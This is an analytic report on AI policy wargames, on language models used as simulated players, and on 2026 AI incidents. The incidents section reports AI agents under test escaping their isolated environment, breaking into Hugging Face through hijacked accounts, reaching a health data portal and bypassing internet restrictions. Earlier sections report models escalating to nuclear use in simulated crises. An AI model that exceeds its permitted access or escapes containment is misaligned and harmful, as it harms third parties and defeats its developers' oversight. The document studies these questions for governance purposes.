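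RAND's summaries present the Rideout and common-ground papers as arguments and don't mention scoring rival strategies across a set of futures. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a test by comparing the net benefits of AI at different levels of risk cost. In his scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one. As an illustration, if two countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 3% a year because it handles AI accidents well while the other grows by 2.5%, the first economy would be about 16% larger after 30 years.

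### Are robust measures just the weak ones?

Measures that do tolerably well in every future may be the ones that require the least sacrifice. Backups for hospitals appeal both to people who fear a Chinese victory and to people who fear an AI takeover, partly because neither group has to give anything up. If the real danger called for stopping a training run, a list of widely acceptable measures might leave out the only one that would work. The worked example has the same problem. Hardening has the smallest maximum regret, but in every column some other response does better, and against an uncontrolled AI hardening loses more than twice as much as joint containment.

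A framework can start with the measure that everyone accepts and include a trigger for something stronger. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to adapt to changing circumstances, and Wasil and colleagues want emergency plans to include "red-lines" that specify when to activate them. In the example, the government could harden its systems immediately and switch to the best response when it learns who attacked. If the delay adds 10 to the lowest possible loss, the plan's regret is 10 whoever the attacker is, compared with up to 25 for hardening alone.

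In exchange for this protection, the plan would have a higher expected loss than immediate joint containment (31 versus 27) if officials were right to put the chance of an uncontrolled AI at 80%. If the delay added more than 25, the plan's greatest regret would also be higher than if the government had hardened its systems and never switched.

Delay may be especially harmful with AI. An essay featured in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that AGI strategy won't have the time to adapt that nuclear strategy had. A trigger for starting negotiations over inspections could therefore come too late. Governments would need to agree on the inspections and train the inspectors beforehand, so that they could send the inspectors in as soon as the trigger was met.

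Parties may also accept a trigger because they expect never to reach it. One factor CFG considered was a leading company crossing a threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards in place. In theory the company should pause, but CFG was very uncertain whether the company would instead find a way to carry on. A trigger is harder to evade if an outside body measures the threshold and the stronger action follows automatically unless someone publicly stops it. Organisers could test a trigger in a single day by asking a group to write it in the morning and then, in the afternoon, having the same people play out the day it fires.

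## Can language models stand in for the players?

Having people write a trigger and then play it out takes a day and gives one result. Many other useful comparisons require far more games. Suppose the designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to know whether a shared goal reduces attacks by the runner-up. If attacks happened in 60% of ordinary games and 40% of games with the shared goal, the designers would need about 97 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The published study covers 43 games over almost four years.

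Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play all 194 games in a few hours. Organisers could change one rule and leave everything else the same, which is almost impossible with people because they arrive with different backgrounds and moods. Working out what the results are evidence of would be harder than running the games.

### From a role prompt to a result

An automated exercise starts with a prompt, a text that tells a model whose part to play and what has happened so far. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes an early system of this kind called Snow Globe. Each prompt ends with a question about what the player does in response, and each player writes a plan without seeing the others'. Another model acts as the facilitator and turns all the plans into a story about the next month or year. Hogan and Brennen added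 the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the facilitator's instructions so that the plans would not always succeed. The system adds the story to the record and begins the next turn. At the end, a person or a model scores the record, for example by noting whether a war broke out.

In one demonstration, Snow Globe played an exercise about AI incidents. In the scenario, a company's chess robot had broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. A single model stood in for the whole management team. It proposed an apology, an investigation and a possible recall, among other measures. When angry employees complained that nobody had told them anything, it suggested open forums and training. The game took less than one minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people.

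The answers were sensible, but the demonstration had only one player, so it lacked the disagreement that is much of what people contribute to an exercise. No lawyer objected that apologizing might amount to admitting liability, and no engineer defended the robot. Snow Globe can also simulate a team with different roles.

The automated facilitator is another weak point. Hogan and Brennen found that it sometimes repeated itself or invented plans the players had not made. If the same model writes both the moves and their consequences, it may also rate its own plans as unusually plausible.

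### Do models escalate, or do the games make them?

Snow Globe's other demonstration was a crisis between two invented countries with nuclear weapons. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had peaceful instructions, in 4 of 20 when one was hawkish, and in 14 of 20 when both were. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 is hard to attribute to chance. One leader's hawkish instructions were to unify his people even if this meant starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the players pursued the goals they were given.

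Rivera and colleagues (2024) found escalation without such instructions. They put AI agents in charge of eight countries, let them choose from 27 types of moves, and scored how far they escalated over time. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports more dramatic results from newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games and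 threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No player chose any of the eight actions that conceded something.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks challenges the idea that models simply tend to escalate. Its authors had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. The authors then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a peaceful solution, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, when the authors told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

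This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's temperament, but each version had only a few runs. The authors also point out that their game, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and used freely written moves, and that they don't know which difference mattered.

Payne's games support both explanations. In one scenario, the instructions told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and a player cited this as a reason to press its advantage. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the deadlines came with different scenarios and so may not be the whole cause. The choice of model mattered too. In the same alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16.

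A fairly cheap experiment could separate these influences. Organisers would run the same crisis with and without a goal of winning, and with a menu or free text, then repeat all four combinations with several models. They should also leave out the random accidents that Payne included to represent the confusion of war. The accidents sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars.

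Whether researchers count by decision or by game also affects how alarming the results look. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 separate scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use never exceeded 1.9%. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it. That is still far below Payne's 95%, but much closer to it than 1.9% is.

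### Playing the same game as people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by three language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, the most capable of the three.

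The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss, and Lamparth and colleagues call their conversations a "farcical harmony". It also made no significant difference whether the prompt described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Hogan and Brennen contrast this with their own finding that changing the players' personas had a clear effect. This may be because Hogan and Brennen's personas stated goals, such as avoiding war at all costs, while Lamparth and colleagues described personalities. If so, organisers can give a model player an objective more reliably than a personality. These models are now old, and newer ones may argue better.

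A more recent comparison, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI governance directly. It uses a simple race between two AI companies. In each round, each company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more in that round. The race ends at a random point after at least five rounds, and the leader wins a prize of 100. But the leader may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with its share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

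The table compares people from an earlier experiment with some of the models. The last four columns group players roughly by how they play: those who start cautiously, those who start aggressively and respond in kind, those who react to falling behind, and those who stick with their previous choice.

| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Cautious | Aggressive | Catch-up | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
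| Humans | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

An organiser who replaced the human players with GPT-5-nano might conclude that companies will mostly race safely, while one who used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite might conclude the opposite. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but Pham and colleagues found that no single factor strongly predicted its choices, whereas people responded mainly to their opponent's previous move. A policy that relied on companies copying a cautious rival could therefore work with people but appear useless when tested with this model.

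The models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The leading models of 2026 would probably do much better, but organisers should run this check on any model before treating its moves as strategy.

### Simulated regulators and treaties

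In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), language models play a user of an AI system, its developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to trust the system, the developer whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. In the paper's main settings, complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on a developer that doesn't comply. If the user adopts the system either way, the developer faces the same choice as a state deciding whether to keep a treaty, and should comply if it expects enforcement more than a third of the time.

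The models did not follow the theory closely and were generally less trusting and less cooperative than it predicts. Buscemi and colleagues also let users see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the system. In single-round games, this encouraged trust and compliance when GPT-4o played all three parts, but trust stayed low when Mistral Large did. A government using these simulations to decide whether to publish its regulator's record would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the model. Based on all their experiments, Buscemi and colleagues warn that making trust conditional may weaken cooperation.

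Simulations of treaties are much rarer. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which model agents negotiate a detailed agreement on advanced AI and then decide whether to keep it. Jensen and colleagues come closest, with 25 scenarios in which a state chooses whether to cooperate with an agreement on nuclear weapons but does not bargain over inspections or penalties. *TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade negotiations between anonymised parties and describes its scope as "non-predictive".

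Other researchers are similarly cautious. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to study theories of conflict without claiming that they behave like human leaders or states. *GPS-Bench* (2026) offers a much stricter way to check such claims than judging whether a simulated debate sounds realistic. It reconstructs what was publicly known before a real policy decision and asks models to predict the outcome, so researchers can test whether having agents play the different actors improves the forecast.

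### A thousand runs of one model

Suppose a model playing a government attacks in 70% of runs, while the officials it represents would attack in 40%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the model's rate. After a thousand, the organisers can report with 95% confidence that the rate lies between 67% and 73%, which is accurate for the model but far above the officials' 40%. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't remove the bias, because every run contains it.

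The formula for the effective number of opinions in a group uses the group's size and *r*, the similarity of answers within it. If *r* is only 0.1, a thousand runs of one model count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about ten independent opinions, and ten thousand runs would still count as about ten.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, but this variation comes from the random way a model picks its words and from the shuffled order of the options. Five officials might instead disagree because one has negotiated with China and another has managed a power grid, and the organisers would learn something new from their reasons.

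Adding other models helps, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. They may share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. In the benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the acting state was North Korea, which may reflect a reasonable judgement or a stereotype they all learned. The same doubt would apply to a model playing China, so replacing Western players with models would not solve the problem of how Western players portray China.

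### Uses that don't require a resemblance to people

Whether these limits matter depends on how the model is used. Suppose a draft treaty requires inspections of any AI training run above a certain size. Organisers tell a model to get around the treaty, and it splits one large run into several smaller ones and combines the results. The drafters can check with engineers whether this would work. If it would, the treaty has a gap, even if no human leader would have thought of it. Failing to find a gap proves much less, because a person might still find one.

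Organisers can also reasonably use language models to check how much a result depends on the players' goals. If a pause holds when the model players' goal is stability but collapses as soon as one player's goal is to win, the organisers know to vary those goals in their next session with people. The same check would show with little effort whether the rules reward attack, a persistent doubt about Intelligence Rising. Models could also suggest moves or failures to include when analysts stress-test a plan against many futures.

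*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) supports this supplementary role. It describes work with emergency preparedness policymakers who were dissatisfied with table-top exercises because it was hard to show in them what many people would be doing at the same time. A language model could simulate the crowd while officials made the decisions. The study presents such simulations as complements to existing tools and warns that people may overlook a model's errors as they come to trust it.

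Sometimes the purpose of an exercise is to study the model's own behaviour. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that teams of people and AI systems will make more strategic decisions, and argues that wargames should study how those teams work. An exercise could give half its groups an AI adviser and see whether those groups escalate sooner than the others. Nobody would have to assume that the model thinks like a minister, because it would be playing itself, but the result would apply only to that model and the instructions it was given.

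The evidence doesn't support using models to predict what a particular leader will do, because the models' choices change with the model used, the deadline and the wording. Even a better model could not agree to something on a stakeholder's behalf. A model playing Kenya's health minister might raise a good objection to a ban on open-weight AI, which the organisers could then put to the real minister. But if the model accepted a compromise, that would not mean Kenya had agreed to it.

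## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bear the exercises out?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Companies and governments then had to respond, and what they did is better evidence of how they behave than anything a player or a language model does in a game.

The incidents of 2026 support fairly well the claim that players foresaw problems, which a dated account of the exercise is enough to show. In some cases they also support the stronger claim that somebody adopted the players' remedy, though the incident rather than the exercise may have been the reason. They hardly support the strongest claim, that the remedy worked, which requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

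### Who knew what, and when

Most of the July dates below come from Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries Reuters' interviews with people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* summarises the company's own August report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* covers an earlier episode, which an independent researcher found. The table also includes an incident in Australia. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal.

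| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face through hijacked user accounts |
| By 26 May | Models under test reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| June | An OpenAI agent gains access to Australia's Medicare system |
| About 9 July | Agents try to leave their test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
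| About 20 July | OpenAI traces the breach to its own agents, and the two companies first discuss it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| August | OpenAI knows about the Australian access |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports it to the Australian government |

It took about nine days from the start of the July intrusion to find out whose agents were responsible. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wait a week for a similar answer, but the resemblance means little because the organisers chose the delay. The incident better supports the players' conclusion that they would need to know who owned the agents as well as what kind of attacker they faced. Hugging Face could already say on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent system" had attacked it, but it took about four more days to connect the attack to OpenAI.

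The players also worried about a rogue AI's goals. Smith and colleagues list this among the exercise's key issues, because the agents in the scenario never communicate and the players had to guess their goals before recommending a response. OpenAI's technical report describes the July break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the cybersecurity tests they had been given. An outsider watching the attack would have had trouble telling it from espionage.

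The exercise was less accurate about where the missing information would be. RAND's players expected to get it from the owners or operators of the affected networks, but in July the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew its own agents were behind it. If officials had called every leading AI company on 14 July to ask if the agents were theirs, OpenAI might have sincerely but wrongly said no. Under an attribution playbook, companies should therefore search their records before they answer, and officials should treat an early denial as provisional.

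Outsiders have continued to find incidents. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, discovered the 13 May probing months after it happened, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but the researchers say the activity went beyond what the company had described. Nobody in the Robot Insurgency played an independent researcher, the hacked company or the developer, so the exercise was unlikely to show how much they would matter.

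### When does the reporting clock start?

Players and analysts in several exercises wanted companies to be required to report serious incidents. Judging roughly from the dates, a law requiring companies to report a breach within 24 hours of learning about it would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public about a day after tracing the agents.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the government after learning of the access, and as many as 40 if it learned on 1 August. The law would have removed most of that delay. But if the company first learned of the access in August, at least a month had already passed by then, and a reporting law does nothing about harm that a company has not noticed.

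A duty to report near misses might have done much more. An OpenAI team had seen the models reach the internet by 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calls the May activity a clear warning sign.

The important warning is easier to recognise afterwards. A laboratory that tests hacking skills probably sees a lot of odd behaviour, and a government office that received reports of all of it would need a way to pick out the few cases that mattered. Even so, an AI system getting past the controls meant to keep it offline is a fairly clear trigger for reporting that an engineer on shift could apply.

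OpenAI's failure in May was mostly a failure to escalate, since somebody did notice the problem. In its August report, OpenAI addresses this directly by promising to centralise and strengthen its incident response process. It also claims that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. That reason makes sense, but disabling them left the most capable models with the least supervision. The company's claim about its guardrails also needs an outside check, because the agents had already found ways round other controls.

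### Why OpenAI's pauses are not the end of the game

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company stopped more of its work in September after another agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

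OpenAI held back a system it thought was unsafe while preparing for a possible stock market listing, when a delayed product could be expensive. This looks like the opposite of Intelligence Rising, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed its final deployment over imminent safety concerns. It refutes a simple reading of the games, that an AI developer will never hold back a system it thinks is unsafe.

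But the decision had much lower stakes than the one at the end of the game, when a team at the top of the technology tree expects the next deployment to decide who wins. OpenAI could repair GPT-6.1 Astra and release it later, and it had other models to sell in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month delay costs a company $2 billion in sales but avoids a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $30 billion. The delay saves an expected $3 billion, so the company gains $1 billion on average by waiting. If the delay also carries a 5% chance of losing a prize worth $100 billion, the expected cost of waiting rises to $7 billion, and the company does better to release the model, even though its opinion of the model's safety hasn't changed.

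OpenAI's pauses resemble the earlier ones that some teams in Intelligence Rising agreed to, when they had less to lose from a delay. The events of 2026 are compatible with the finding about final deployment but don't confirm it, because nobody has yet had to make that choice. OpenAI had also just embarrassed itself publicly by accidentally hacking another company, which gave it reasons to pause that a player with a clean record would not have.

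News coverage is also an unreliable guide to how often companies pause. OpenAI's pauses became public, but a company that sees a troubling test result and carries on has little reason to announce it.

The July breach exposed a problem with Intelligence Rising. The game's safety roll happens when a team deploys its finished system, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model under test. Delaying its release would not have prevented the breach. A revised game could add a smaller roll whenever a team trains or tests a powerful system, so that teams would need secure testing long before the last turn.

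### When the repairs cause the outage

The United States had a different kind of crisis in November, when an outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users and a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the likely cause was companies' rush to patch newly discovered software weaknesses, which AI tools have made easier to find. The top US intelligence official said the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, and that no state had coordinated them.

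On this account, a maintenance problem caused the incident, and there was no attacker to identify. RAND's players had prepared mainly for China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and a President who acted on any of those suspicions would have been responding to the wrong cause. The case supports the players' request for faster analysis, as long as the analysts are free to conclude that there was no attacker.

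The incident casts doubt on the players' list of no-regret actions, which included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure. Patching is one of the most basic ways to do this, and here it probably grounded planes. The companies may still have been right to hurry, since criminals could have exploited the same weaknesses. But "no-regret" was too strong a label for a measure with side effects this serious. The players also asked for better estimates of side effects, which now looks like one of their more useful requests.

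Democrats criticised the administration for being slow to explain the outages clearly, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Players in two of RAND's four runs had wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

Within days, national cyber director Sean Cairncross lost his job, although accounts differ on whether President Trump fired him or he left amicably. He had been implementing a June executive order meant to give the government more visibility into AI models before release. In RAND's exercise, the same people hold the same offices in both turns. An organiser could easily replace the senior cyber official between turns and see whether the newcomer can find and use the plan.

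The June order addresses the most common request in RAND's exercises, which is for the government to have a better view of advanced AI. The order came before the Hugging Face breach but did not prevent it, possibly because it focuses on models that are about to be released, while the breach came mainly from a model that OpenAI was using only for research. The order also had only a month to take effect.

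### A channel to Beijing

A back channel to China is the clearest example of governments agreeing to something players had requested. RAND's players wanted it set up in advance so that both countries would already be familiar with the risk. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

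Talks have continued since then, but few details are public. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two countries to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the warning channel and what would happen after an alert.

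Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a looser statement by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to verify compliance. The next day Trump, who had previously opposed regulation, announced that there would be "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

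Whether an incident prompts an alert depends on the threshold, and two specialists quoted by VOA differ on what that might be. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Read literally, Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the Australian one, because that happened in a third country. Chan's threshold probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

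That last case is awkward for exercises built around the United States and China. The government that needed a prompt warning in 2026 was an American ally, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have provided one. Some of RAND's recommendations include wider arrangements with allies, but these have attracted much less attention than the channel to China.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its leading AI companies to report serious incidents. An American official could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents on 14 July, because OpenAI did not yet know about them. The channel may still prove valuable in a worse crisis, but nobody has publicly reported using it, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

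### Promises by companies and demands by governments

According to the Associated Press and other outlets, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, and it covers internal controls and an external auditor. It does not create such a reporting duty, and no court can enforce it. Participants in the exercises wanted governments to judge AI risks independently of developers. An external auditor would meet that aim only partly at best, particularly if the company chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor sees.

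Outside evaluators could see more if they worked inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this arrangement in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An outside evaluator working at OpenAI in May could have seen the same warning as the company's own team, but that would have helped only if the evaluator had been free to tell someone outside the company or able to insist that the tests stop.

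The European Commission's requests for information are a stronger instrument, because the EU's AI Act lets it fine developers of general-purpose models for ignoring a formal request or giving a misleading answer. But officials need to know what to ask. A request in June about agents attacking other companies might have received a truthful answer that left out the problem entirely.

It is not clear what the auditors and evaluators have found since, or what the Commission has learned from its requests. A signature, a promise of access or a letter shows that someone has started to adopt a remedy. Better evidence of success would be a case where one of these outsiders found a danger and stopped it before it harmed anyone.

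### Did an exercise cause any of this?

We can't conclude that the governments built a channel in 2026 because RAND's players asked for one in 2025. The idea had already come out of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab by 2023, and the July breach gave both governments an obvious reason to act, with or without the exercises.

AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which reports on the White House's fact sheet, does not mention an exercise. This is weak evidence that exercises had no influence, since a fact sheet would rarely explain where an idea came from. Proof of influence would have to come from a source such as an internal memo or an official who remembers changing a draft after a session.

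There is good evidence that officials took part in exercises, including RAND's European sessions and the Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe. Some may have gained new ideas there, but they may also have attended because they already held those ideas. Organisers could learn more by inviting two similar agencies, running the exercise with one this year and the other next year, and checking which had written a usable plan before the second exercise.

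### Counting the misses

RAND had run nine AI scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven. If each had, say, a 20% chance of resembling some real event in the following year by luck, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. Readers would remember a match, and few would ask how many scenarios had matched nothing.

This gets worse when events only have to match a scenario loosely. In Cyber Surprise, AI rapidly repairs weaknesses in Chinese networks. AI also seems to have sped up repairs in November, but those were American companies' own patches, and they caused outages in the United States. That could count as a successful forecast or a complete miss, depending on how much of the scenario has to match.

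A fairer method is to start from the full list of findings. Smith and colleagues record seven key issues from the Robot Insurgency, and the July breach clearly raised three of them: who was responsible, whether more attacks would follow, and what the agents were trying to do. The other four (dangerous machines, vulnerable infrastructure, the side effects of emergency measures and the public's reaction) mattered much less in July, although two of them came up in November. Three out of seven is a respectable result for an exercise that was not presented as a prediction, but another reader might score it differently. Organisers could avoid such disputes by publishing the criteria for a match before an incident happens.

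The 2026 incidents also do not test the most extreme requests, because no incident was as severe as the crises the players faced. The Los Angeles scenario begins with 26 deaths. In 2026, nobody had to shut down thousands of robots, restore a country's payments system from backups or coordinate allies over compromised telephone networks. Delays did much less harm than in the exercises. A week of uncertainty about Hugging Face mostly embarrassed OpenAI, while in the Los Angeles scenario the United States might have spent that week mobilising against China.
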